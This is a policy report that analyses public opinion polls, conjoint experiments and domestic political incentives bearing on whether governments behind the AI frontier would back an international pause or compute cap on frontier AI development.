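Mentioning a vague downside makes little difference to support. YouGov told people that regulation might slow AI down, and support was about as high as for AXA's break, which had no stated downside. A more important YouGov question for governments behind the frontier was whether people's own country, or the European Union, should enforce its rules on big technology companies even at the risk of annoying President Trump.

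| Country | AXA 2023: a break, no cost named | YouGov 2025: regulation, even if AI slows down | YouGov 2025: enforce rules on big technology companies, even if it annoys Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 76% | 76% | 74% |
| Britain | 73% | 78% | 75% |
| Spain | 73% | 73% | 65% |
| Germany | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Romania | Not asked | 55% | 43% |

The three questions concern different policies, so comparing the columns gives only a rough idea of how naming a drawback affects support. Support holds up in Australia and Britain but drops in Spain and Romania. English and colleagues warn that Trump's unpopularity probably accounts for part of the support in the third column. A threat of tariffs on a named industry might frighten people more. Many respondents may also see slower AI as a benefit, which would explain why mentioning it reduces support so little.

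Offering a milder policy has a much larger effect. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, run by a group that studies public support for AI oversight. The questions set one policy against another and included the counterargument. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

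That 21% is about a third of the 64% who supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute's poll eight months earlier. The samples and wording differ, and a ban sounds harsher than a pause. But many people who support a pause when it is the only option offered probably want somebody to act, and would accept standards instead. A government that backed a pause would face that alternative in a parliamentary debate, because the opposition could propose standards and say that it too wanted AI to be safe.

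Balanced wording lowers support less. In April 2023 Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, asked Americans about a pause in more neutral terms than YouGov had used shortly before. They found 51% in favour and 25% against, compared with 58% to 61% in favour for YouGov's versions of the question.

The evidence is weakest on whether people would still want a pause if China, or any other country, carried on, because none of the polls described here asked about this. In a Gallup survey of Americans from spring 2025, made with a think tank called the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most people must hold both views, and a question that named a rival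 would force them to choose between them.

The rival argument would work differently in Brazil or Kenya, which have no lead to lose. An opponent there would more likely say that a limit would keep the present leaders ahead, or that a neighbouring country that refused to sign would attract the investment. Indians might think of China first. A pollster who copied the American wording would miss these differences, so the question should name the rival that local opponents would name.

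A government could test these effects before it took a position, by splitting a national sample at random into four groups:

- The first group hears only the proposal, such as a one-year pause on training systems more powerful than today's.
- The second also hears that the pause could delay new medicines and economic growth.
- The third hears that one named country has refused to join.
- The fourth chooses between the pause and mandatory safety tests.

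Respondents should also be able to say that they have no opinion. About 400 people per group, or 1,600 in all, would be enough to detect a ten-point difference, and a smaller one would hardly change a minister's decision. If half of the Brazilians in the first group supported the pause but only a fifth of those in the fourth chose it, the government would win more support at home by backing safety tests. If support stayed near half in the second and third groups, the opposition's best arguments would have had little effect, at least in the mild form an interviewer can read out in a minute.

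## Specifying who is bound and what they get in return

A poll question about a one-year pause still leaves out who must stop. A Brazilian government might be backing a halt for a few American and Chinese companies, or a limit that would also apply to a university in Campinas, and the same voter could welcome the halt and reject the limit. Most proposals follow one of three designs:

- A leaders-only halt stops the companies at the frontier and lets everyone else carry on.
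- An equal cap sets one upper limit for developers in every country.
- A cap with sharing sets the same limit but gives countries behind the frontier something in return, such as access to the best models, computing power or money.

### What each design costs

If a halt binds only the leaders, a country behind the frontier loses the next generation of models and whatever its hospitals and companies would have done with them, but its own developers lose nothing. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think India, which is not yet pushing the frontier, is more immediately concerned with spreading the use of AI and managing the consequences. Such a country could keep adopting existing models throughout a halt.

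The leading companies rarely offer this design by itself. Amodei would support a complete pause only under a verifiable global agreement that includes China, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO backs global AI pause if China agrees* (2026), and he doubts that such an agreement would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists his preferred measures, including national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Export controls and limits on distillation mostly restrict countries trying to catch up, since the leaders already have the chips and have no stronger models to copy. A minister who wants to back a halt on the leaders therefore has to check whether the proposal also includes measures like these.

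A cap that is the same for every country could restrict quite small projects. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, at about $5.6 million in rented chip time. At the same prices, a run at the limit would cost about $1.4 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. Many science ministries could afford that. A country that joined would also have to put its larger clusters of chips under monitoring and accept restrictions on research. Companies that had already trained bigger models could keep selling them, so an equal limit would still leave countries in unequal positions.

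A cap with sharing imposes the same restrictions, so its value depends on what the country gets in return. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that including developing countries in AI governance means "not seats at the table but capability provision", so that they can evaluate models and regulate purchases themselves. It recommends an international fund to build that ability, slower timetables for countries that lack it, and contract clauses to prevent dependence on one supplier. A Chinese university has some interest in recommending this, since Chinese companies would be natural suppliers.

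The form of the return also matters, because some forms are easier to take back than others. Access to a model that runs in an American data centre can end overnight, as it did for foreign users of Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Chips on a country's own soil are harder to take back, although under a cap they would sit in monitored buildings. Money is the safest return once the leaders have paid it, but it cannot buy what the cap forbids.

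| Design | Who must stop | What a country behind the frontier gives up | What it gets, besides a lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders-only halt | The few companies at the frontier | The next generation of foreign models, while the halt lasts | Time to catch up |
| Equal cap | Anyone who would exceed the limit | Foreign models above the limit, any large model of its own, and the free use of big chip clusters | Nothing |
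| Cap with sharing | Anyone who would exceed the limit | The same as under an equal cap | Model access, computing power or money, if the leaders keep their promise |

### The lock-in argument

The worry that a freeze would lock in the current ranking of countries rests on five steps:

1. AI is becoming a main source of national wealth. United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* describes how advantage in trade is moving from labour, raw materials and factories to data, digital infrastructure and algorithms.
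2. Most of that advantage is going to economies that were already dominant.
3. Countries that can neither build models nor adapt them will depend on those that can. Developing countries already recognise this risk, according to CSIS's *An Open Door*, a study from a Washington think tank.
4. A cap forbids the training runs with which a latecomer would close the gap, and lets the leaders keep their existing models, engineers and customers.
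5. The leaders would have a large say in when to lift the cap, and they would profit from keeping it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which is truer of some countries than others. South Korea has the engineers, the money and the memory-chip industry to try for a large model, so a cap would take away an option it could use. Kenya would probably not train a system above the limit in the next ten years with or without a treaty. Its government would give up an option it had no plans to use, although voters can resent that too. The fifth step is weaker against a pause with a fixed end date than against a cap.

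Developing countries have made this argument about industrial policy and nuclear weapons. Ha-Joon Chang, a South Korean economist, argued in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) that rich countries used tariffs and subsidies to grow and then pressed poorer ones to give up both. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister and later foreign minister, attacked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. The treaty let the five countries that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, while other members agreed to go without them in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. India never signed the treaty, although it paired a cap on weapons with shared technology.

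Almost every other developing country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Brazil, which held out until 1998. Presumably most of them thought that a world with fewer nuclear powers was safer, and that bombs would not have made them richer. The second reason would be hard to apply to AI, which could make countries richer.

On AI, the worry about lock-in sometimes comes from people who want a pause. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026), a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, criticises the September summit in New Delhi of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The leaders' declaration promised access, safety and cooperation but no restraint on frontier development. MK wants India to call for a temporary, verifiable pause, with independent evaluators inside the frontier companies and agreed capability thresholds that trigger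 more testing or a halt. But the pause "cannot become a device for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead". A halt that bound only those in the lead would meet this condition.

Other writing on behalf of developing countries is less specific about the design of a pause or cap. *AI and the Global South* (2026), a research paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls for regulation that builds safeguards while promoting innovation. A government could quote that in favour of a leaders-only halt or against an equal cap.

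### Would a halt let others catch up?

If the American and Chinese companies stop and nobody else has to, their lead should shrink. Scher and colleagues think the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. It would not need to spend as much as the leaders did. *Appropriate Technology for the Digital Age* (2025), a paper on the Thai foreign ministry's website, presents DeepSeek's cheap models as a potentially more inclusive route for developing countries, provided those countries build the skills to adopt and adapt the technology.

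Which countries catch up depends on which ones stop. *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026), a report for the Indian news site Rediff, quotes the common doubt that "if the US stops then maybe China will go ahead". If both countries stop, the gains go first to the strongest developers elsewhere, who are likely to be in wealthy countries with chips and engineers. Kenya might then trail five countries instead of two.

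A leaders-only halt also becomes harder to justify once another company catches up. If the leaders stopped because more powerful systems are dangerous, a French or Korean company that drew level and kept going would create the same danger. The halt would have to cover that company too, which would make it an equal cap. The newcomer would still be much better off than under an equal cap today, because it would be level with the leaders when the freeze came. A government that backs a leaders-only halt should therefore want the agreement to specify what happens when somebody catches up.

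### Would a race widen the gap further?

The other reply to the lock-in argument is that the race itself may lock countries in. UNDP's *Hope for responsible technological progress* warns that an AI "arms race" could deepen the digital divide, and that concentrated ownership would widen the gap between north and south. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* describes one way this could happen. Many developing countries hope to move straight from farming to selling office work abroad. AI systems able to replace remote employees, which Amodei and others expect by the end of the 2020s, would probably undercut these countries' office workers on price and remove the early steps of export-led growth.

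Americans also tend to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 51% expect this and 7% expect the gap to narrow. But 43% think it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, so even those who expect a wider gap may not support giving up the lead.

This reply is stronger for future systems than for present ones, because every design leaves existing models in use, and those can already do a good deal of clerical work. Delay also helps a country only if it uses the time. UNDP notes that developing countries first need investment in energy, digital infrastructure and skills. A two-year halt would leave little time to build power stations.

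Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different designs. The lock-in argument is about an equal cap, and the catch-up reply is about a leaders-only halt, so both can be correct. The warning about the race applies to any design that slows the strongest systems, including an equal cap, but someone who accepts that warning might still refuse to sign an agreement that doesn't include sharing. In a parliamentary debate, the opposition will attack the equal cap whatever the government has proposed. A minister who can name the companies that must stop can answer that attack much more easily.

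### What happens when pollsters vary the design

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature adds to support. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, ran one with 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Each person compared pairs of proposals for international AI governance and rated each proposal separately. The proposals differed in four ways:

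- The number of countries taking part was 40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195.
- The author was the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together.
- Enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent.
- The subject was user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or the risks of AI in general.

People most strongly preferred proposals with many participating countries. Across the countries surveyed, they preferred proposals written by the UN, and they strongly supported some forms of enforcement. Proposals about user data got the most support, although respondents most often named weapons and job losses as their worries. The researchers do not know why, and wonder whether people expect governance to work better on privacy.

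Gallego and colleagues present these findings in slides, where they ask for comments on new data and chart each country's results without printing the values. The chart for India shows how often people there chose proposals with a given feature, where 50% would mean that the feature made no difference. Its scale implies that all the Indian values lie between about 42% and 57%, so no feature changed Indian choices very much. The slides give no figure for how Indians responded to global enforcement, or to a proposal from India and Brazil. The UN was the preferred author, which gives advisers reason to doubt that Indians would rally behind a plan because India wrote it.

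The experiment did not vary which countries must stop or what any country gets in return. A treaty with 160 members could restrict all of them or only two. The preference for broad membership therefore shows that people want all countries to take part, but not whether they want them all to bear the same burden.

A more recent conjoint experiment includes more countries behind the AI frontier. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. The proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and varied in aim (safety or innovation), author (government or technology firms) and level (national or international). Across all seven countries, aiming for safety rather than innovation raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points. The effects of author and level were about a quarter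 as large.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Britain | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
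| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| China | Safety, but not statistically significant | Government | National |

People in all five countries behind the frontier preferred international rules, while people in the two leading countries did not. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where opinion also varies with a country's competitive position. The pattern suggests that governments such as Brazil's or India's could take AI to an international forum with little domestic opposition. The preference is small, though, and strongest for warfare, where a machine error can affect other countries.

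The Indian results are the least reliable. More than half of the Indian respondents failed an attention check, and the panel included so few people with little education that the researchers had to count some respondents up to 17 times. The Indian preference for safety is statistically significant without this weighting but narrowly misses significance with it. Across all seven countries combined, people with high incomes, university education and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than people with none of these. The more advantaged group is also the most likely to work for a company that a cap would restrict.

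No participant in either experiment was asked to judge a pause or a cap. A version that tested these policies would replace the list of subjects with the choices in this section: who must stop, for how long, and whether countries behind the frontier get models, chips, money or nothing.

### Whom people would trust to run it

Any limit on AI needs someone to enforce it. In Pew's 2025 survey, Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Trust varied widely between countries. The table shows some of these differences beside a more general measure, the share of people who agreed that their country should cooperate on global challenges even if it meant sacrificing some national interests. That measure comes from Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results*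 (2025), a poll of 36,405 adults in 34 countries.

| Country | Trust EU on AI | Trust US on AI | Trust China on AI | Would compromise some national interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 44% | 64% | 27% | 81% |
| South Korea | 53% | 58% | 21% | 73% |
| Kenya | 58% | 62% | 61% | 72% |
| Nigeria | 72% | 79% | 79% | 71% |
| South Africa | 42% | 50% | 57% | 70% |
| Brazil | 26% | 35% | 32% | 64% |
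| Britain | 56% | 37% | 24% | 52% |
| Indonesia | 58% | 54% | 64% | 45% |

If Washington and Beijing enforced a limit together, people would have to trust both. Majorities did so in only three of Pew's 25 countries: Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, all emerging economies. Indians and South Koreans tended to trust the United States and not China, while Britons and Brazilians mostly trusted neither. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) found that Americans and Chinese each put the most trust in their own government and the least in the rival's. The UN may be easier to defend as the enforcer. In the Rockefeller poll, a global average of 58% had some or a great deal of trust in it, which fits the preference that Gallego and colleagues found, although trusting an organisation in general is different from trusting it to inspect data centres.

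Enthusiasts may also be less suspicious of the leaders than the lock-in argument implies. In Brazil, 58% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. Worried Brazilians, who should otherwise like the idea of a limit, might therefore distrust an American-led deal more than excited Brazilians would.

The 81% figure for Indians willing to compromise overstates support for any particular sacrifice, because the question used an agree-or-disagree format and did not mention AI or what the country would give up. Across all 34 countries, 55% agreed. When people had to choose, 46% wanted their country to pursue its own interests even if others disagreed, and 44% wanted it to compromise. The largest group, 37%, said cooperation was important but not at the expense of national interests. Among people optimistic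 about their national economy, 66% were willing to compromise, compared with 48% of pessimists. Excitement about AI tends to go with economic optimism, so excited publics could be more open to a fair deal than their excitement suggests.

### What climate agreements show

Climate treaties are the closest precedent, and governments have tried more than one design. The UN climate convention of 1992 gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities" and expected rich countries to act first. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries and none for China or India, much as a leaders-only halt would. That exemption helped keep the United States from ratifying the protocol. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without new commitments from developing countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 asked every country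 to set its own target, with rich countries paying part of the cost. Rich countries had promised $100 billion a year by 2020 but, by the OECD's count, reached that sum only in 2022.

*A Fair Share* (Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues, 2013) reports a choice experiment in which people in the United States and China chose between ways of dividing up emissions cuts. The cuts could be based on each country's past emissions, its present emissions, its income, or an equal right to emit for every person. Americans preferred the rule based on present emissions and disliked equal rights per person. The Chinese preferred the rule based on past emissions and liked the one based on present emissions least. In both countries people favoured the rule that cost their own country least, and this preference was stronger in China. If opinion on AI works the same way, Indians will consider it fair to limit the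 leaders in AI, while Americans will consider it fair to limit everybody.

Sharing money can widen support for a global policy. *Majority Support for Global Redistributive and Climate Policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports surveys of 40,680 people in 20 countries, including India, Brazil, South Korea and Britain, that found majorities for climate policies that share costs and revenue across the world. In a separate part of the study, about three-quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported a worldwide carbon price that would pay everyone the same sum, although the typical Westerner would lose money. This is the closest thing to polling on an AI cap with sharing, and support was lowest in the United States, which would have to share the most AI.

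The comparison with climate policy fails in several ways. Rich countries caused much of the present warming, which gives poorer ones a claim to compensation. The leading AI companies owe no comparable debt, so countries behind the frontier would have to ask for a share of AI's benefits as a condition of their consent. Cutting emissions also closes mines where people work now, whereas a cap on AI training mostly prevents models that nobody in the country has built. Opponents of a cap would therefore have fewer lost jobs to point to and would have to campaign on the benefits people had hoped for.

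The largest difference between climate agreements and a cap on AI is how much an exemption matters. A small country that keeps burning coal barely changes the atmosphere, but a company can move its chips to a small country outside an AI cap and train the system that everybody else has agreed not to build. Permanent exemptions like Kyoto's would therefore be hard to reconcile with a cap. This gives even a small government some bargaining power, because the others need its signature and can reasonably be asked to pay for it.

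## Judging whether opinion would move a government

Majority support for a cap benefits a government only if some supporters reward it for acting on their wishes. For that to happen, people must care about the issue, notice where their government stands, connect its position with their own interests, and have some way to reward or punish it. If any of these conditions is missing, the government can back or oppose a limit with few political consequences at home.

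A government can lose votes by backing a popular policy if opponents are more likely than supporters to vote on the issue. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of voters support a pause and 25% oppose it. If one in fifty supporters and one in ten opponents would change their vote over it, backing the pause wins at most 1.2% of the electorate and loses up to 2.5%. Polls usually measure how many people support or oppose a policy, but rarely how many would change their vote over it.

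### Whether people care

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. The highest recent figure for AI's salience comes from Public First's poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media reported in June 2026 that slightly more than one person in three counted the development of AI as a leading concern for the coming five years, which put it above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. Seven of the countries are emerging economies: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam.

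The figure combines all 15 countries, so an adviser in Jakarta cannot treat it as Indonesia's. If the eight wealthy countries averaged 45%, for example, the seven emerging ones would average only about 21%. GZERO Media gives country results only for the poll's question about whether AI will make society better or worse. Positive answers exceeded negative ones by the widest margin in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Hopeful people have less reason to name AI as a worry, although many Indians are both hopeful and nervous.

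A ranking question also reminds people that AI exists, whereas an open-ended question does not. In 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries an open-ended question about the most important problem facing their country. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) sorts the answers into 12 categories, none of which is AI or technology. The median share was 23% for the economy, 10% for work, 8% for politics and 7% for safety and security.

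The gap between the two formats can be very large. Ipsos' *What Worries the World* (2026) asks people in 30 countries to choose their three most worrying topics, and 33% chose crime and violence in February. That is almost five times the share who volunteered any kind of safety problem to Gallup. The surveys cover different countries, and Ipsos counts three answers per person, but a similar drop would leave AI far below the economy. In Britain, 21% told Gallup that immigration was the country's biggest problem, although AI outranked immigration in Public First's poll as a whole.

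Gallup's other categories may include some worry about AI. A person who expects software to take their job would probably answer "unemployment", which Gallup counts under work. In the typical high-income country 4% named work, compared with 20% in the typical lower-middle-income country. An AI limit could matter more in poorer countries if voters came to see it as a jobs policy. Otherwise it has to compete with more basic needs. In low-income countries, 38% of people named the economy or affording food and shelter, compared with 21% in high-income ones.

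Salience matters for elections, at least in the United States. According to Gallup's *Economic Anxiety Is a Global Problem*, the party that Americans thought better able to handle the top problem won 17 of the 19 presidential elections for which Gallup has data. Salience can also change within months. The share of Americans naming an economic problem rose from 25% in February to 37% in May and fell to 28% in July (Gallup 2026). A serious AI accident could raise the salience of a pause just as quickly, so an adviser should check salience again just before the government commits itself.

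### Whether people notice and make the connection

Governments can keep unpopular policies for decades if voters rarely think about them. The United States still keeps about a hundred nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, although much of the public there dislikes it. Onderco (2025), in *Europe's Nuclear Umbrella*, attributes this to the issue's low salience and officials' control of the policy. A UN General Assembly vote on AI would be even less visible than an airbase. Most voters would hear of it only if an opposition party attacked it, a large company threatened to leave, or parliament had to pass a law.

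Voters consider security policy when they know where parties or candidates stand on it. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) asked people in Israel and the United States to choose between invented parties or candidates whose policies and traits varied randomly. Security policy affected their choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than the politicians' gender, race or experience.

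But the experiment prompted respondents to notice how the parties differed, and a real issue would probably fail because voters didn't notice. Israeli respondents saw the two parties' policies side by side and had to say which were the same and which were different before they could vote. Voters in Nairobi get no such comparison. The result suggests that a foreign-policy position can lose a party votes once an opponent has publicised it, though AI limits lack the long history that makes security a familiar issue in Israel.

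Voters also have to see what a limit would do for them. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in Britain are worried about AI's economic effects, and half think the impact will be worse than a normal recession. Lippert found that more people expected job losses than gains in almost every country. But a minister who proposed a pause to address these fears would face the objection that companies could keep replacing staff with existing models.

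Some people think of AI policy as a matter for somebody else. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, which draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, quotes a former teacher in Lancashire: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Someone who feels that way may tell a pollster they support a cap but never think of it when voting.

### Whether leaders follow the public

Experiments suggest that politicians respond to public opinion, at least when it is strong and they know about it. Tomz and colleagues presented current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, with an invented crisis in which gunmen had crossed from Lebanon through a tunnel. The researchers told some members, chosen at random, that more than 75% of voters wanted to attack the gunmen's bases, and the others that more than 75% opposed it. Members were more willing to attack when told that the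 public was in favour, and they expected a government that defied the public to suffer heavy political damage.

According to the article's supplementary information, the researchers contacted 288 people and 87 answered, three-quarters of whom had already left parliament. With about 43 people in each group, only a difference of roughly 20 points or more could be distinguished from chance, so the effect was probably large. The invented public was also demonstrating in the streets, and it is hard to imagine people doing that over a limit on computing power.

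Peez and Bethke (2023), in *Does Public Opinion on Foreign Policy Affect Elite Preferences*, asked 253 American foreign-policy practitioners about a real issue, sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. Among those who first saw polls showing strong public support for more sanctions, 76.3% favoured increasing them, compared with 68.0% of the rest. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that 8.3-point difference is about 11 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Peez and Bethke think the effect was smaller than in other studies partly because many participants already knew what the public wanted and agreed with it.

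*Atomic Responsiveness* reports a third experiment, in which high public support made British parliamentarians and American and British officials more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that has none. The effect was weaker for retaliation, perhaps because people already have firm views on that. Politicians have had little time to form firm views on AI caps, so public opinion should influence them more on that issue.

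In all these experiments the researchers told participants what the public thought, but a real minister has to find out, and often guesses. Heaton, writing about research at the University of East Anglia, reports that British foreign policy seems to respond more to politicians' assumptions about media influence than to the coverage itself. Some MPs apply a "Daily Mail test", imagining how a tabloid would present a policy before they decide on it. A government might therefore avoid a cap because it fears hostile coverage that would never have appeared. A good national poll would be more useful to that government than any general finding about responsiveness.

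How far public opinion moves a government also depends on the kind of decision. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's *In Search of Soft Power* compared opinion in 58 countries about American foreign policy with those countries' decisions in 2003. Opinion had a large effect on whether a country sent troops to Iraq, even after controls for military and economic power, but only small effects on policy towards the International Criminal Court and on votes in the UN General Assembly. A vote for a cap looks much more like the court and UN decisions than like sending troops. Plouffe (2025) also finds a link between public attitudes to foreign countries and UN voting, and explains it partly by officials' career incentives, since a diplomat gains little by departing from the government's general line.

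Competitive elections make some difference, but American pressure can offset it. *Democracy and multilateralism*, a statistical study of voting in the UN General Assembly, separates what governments want from what the United States can pressure them into. It finds that poor democracies disagree with American positions more than autocracies do, and are readier to take symbolic stands that may cost them aid. They still vote with Washington more often, because American threats to tie aid to votes are more credible when aimed at them. A poor democracy whose public wanted a cap on AI might therefore vote for one as a gesture, but then be influenced more by an American government opposed to the cap than by its own voters.

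Public opinion has less weight where elections are weak. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Nuanced Relationship Between Public Opinion and Foreign Policy*, Eghosa Osaghae, who heads the Nigerian Institute of International Affairs, attributes its limited influence in Africa to long histories of authoritarian rule, poor accountability and a lack of polling. Some of the publics most enthusiastic about AI, in countries such as Egypt and the Gulf states, are among those least able to vote out a government that signed a cap. Their rulers might still worry about unrest, but more over bread prices than over limits on AI training.

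### Bargaining abroad and at home at once

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam compared diplomacy to a game on two boards. A leader bargains with foreign governments on one board and with parliament, parties, ministries and interest groups at home on the other. Any of these domestic groups may be able to block the result. Putnam calls all the agreements that would win approval at home the country's win-set. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

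Suppose the Indonesian parliament would ratify a cap on AI only if Indonesia got guaranteed access to the best models, and the US Senate would ratify only a cap that bound every country. A cap on every country without guaranteed access would fail in Jakarta, and a halt that bound only the leading AI countries would fail in Washington. A cap on every country that guaranteed Indonesia access could pass in both. If the Senate also refused to share models, no agreement could be ratified in both countries.

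A small win-set makes agreement less likely but can help a negotiator get better terms. The Indonesian minister can tell the Americans that parliament will reject any treaty without chips or model access, but this works only if parliament might actually do so. If Indonesians don't care about the issue, the minister can sign almost anything but has little to bargain with, because American diplomats can read the same polls. A worried public can therefore help a government that intends to demand large concessions.

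Putnam's account also helps to show when the political risk arises. A General Assembly resolution that calls for talks on a cap needs no ratification, so a government can usually support it without asking anyone at home. A treaty normally goes to parliament, where a party that ignored the resolution may decide to oppose the treaty. A government that signs and then loses that vote annoys both its opponents at home and its partners abroad. Putnam calls this failure to ratify involuntary defection. A cautious government would count votes in parliament before it signed.

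Goldsmith and Horiuchi observe that Putnam pays very little attention to how public opinion changes. An adviser who treats the win-set as fixed would overlook the possibility that the government could enlarge it by persuading the public.

### When voters take their cue from leaders

Most people have no settled view on a cap measured in computing operations. On unfamiliar issues, they often adopt the position of someone they trust, such as a party leader. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) describes how this usually works in the United States. When leading politicians agree, the people who follow politics most closely move towards the shared position, and when the parties disagree, their attentive supporters move apart. Opinions polled before any party has taken a position may therefore change during a campaign.

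Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the public and national security professionals think differently about nuclear weapons because the public pays little attention to the subject and knows little about it. Logan also describes public support for using the weapons as easy to shift. The public likewise pays little attention to AI caps and knows little about them. Where supporters of the governing party already trust the state more on AI than opposition supporters do, they would probably follow the government first, while opposition supporters waited for their own leaders.

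Governments may have limited influence over public opinion. Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff ran five survey experiments for *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion About Foreign Policy* (2017) and found that cues from peers affected people's opinions at least as much as cues from politicians. If software workers in Bangalore tell their friends that a cap would end their careers, a minister's speech may not persuade those friends to support it.

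Leaders can also choose how to describe a limit. They can present it as a safety measure, as a move in the race between the United States and China, or as a question of national independence. No published experiment seems to have tested all three descriptions on the same proposal, so the available evidence is indirect:

- **Safety** has the best support, since it was the aim that people preferred in Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, though only weakly in India.
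- **The race** may not work abroad as it does in America. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 of Public First's 15 countries, including Canada, Britain and France, think China is already ahead in AI. An opponent there could say that a pause would confirm China's lead, and a supporter could say that it is the only way to stop China.
- **National independence** can be used by either side. More than three-quarters of the people in the same poll thought it important to keep their data inside their own country. A government could present a cap as a brake on foreign companies, and its opponents could call it a foreign ban on national models. Most people who distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so independence may not affect many votes if it means giving up a convenient tool.

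One experiment could measure the effects of both descriptions and party cues. A pollster would take a single proposal, such as a one-year pause for frontier AI companies, and randomly present it with one of the three descriptions or none. Separately, the pollster would tell respondents, at random, that the governing party supports the pause, that the main opposition party does, or nothing about parties. With 2,400 respondents, each description group would have 600 people and each party-cue group 800, enough to detect differences of about eight and seven points respectively. The closest published model is *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025), which includes an experiment on leaders' cues about arms control in NATO countries.

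If the governing party's endorsement raised support among its own voters and lowered it equally among the opposition's, the government would gain no support overall and would make a quiet issue partisan. It would do better to seek the opposition's agreement before announcing anything.

### Firms, unions and ministries

A government's position on a cap may have little to do with public opinion. Technology firms that sell cloud services or are building data centres can lose a lot of money from a cap, and they employ lobbyists to oppose it. Unions might welcome slower automation but want the jobs building data centres. A digital ministry that has promised a national model, a defence ministry that buys American systems and a foreign ministry that wants to take part in the talks will give the same minister different advice.

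Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page compared the preferences of American foreign-policy officials with those of several groups in *Who Influences US Foreign Policy?* (2005). Business leaders with international interests had the strongest and most consistent influence, followed by experts. Labour had less, and the general public had considerably less than business or experts. The study covers one wealthy country, and business may have influenced some of the experts, but anyone who claims that voters drive a government's AI policy has to show that the influence of business and experts doesn't explain it better.

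Onderco's book describes how officials can keep control while appearing to listen. He borrows the political scientist Peter Mair's distinction between responsiveness, or meeting voters' short-term demands, and responsibility, which includes a country's long-term needs and its commitments to other states. Officials in the countries that host American nuclear weapons put responsibility first but make symbolic concessions to public feeling, such as observing meetings of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. A government with a nervous public and close ties to Washington could do the same on AI by sending an observer to talks on a cap it does not intend to join.

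To tell whether public opinion or organised interests explain a government's position, an adviser needs a country where the two favour different policies. If a government with a worried public but large data-centre investments opposes a cap, organised interests probably decided its position. If it changes its position soon after a poll or a close election, while the companies' interests stay the same, opinion is the better explanation. Pressure from an ally can outweigh both. The Dutch government has restricted exports of advanced chip-making machines to China, as Washington wished, although sales to China were valuable to the Dutch manufacturer and voters were not demanding a ban.

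### A checklist for one country

In the table, "support" means that a government would probably gain at home by backing a limit, "opposition" means that it would probably lose, and "indifference" means that few votes would change either way. Signs of indifference in the first two rows usually outweigh poll findings on support for a pause, and leave the decision to ministries, companies and allies.

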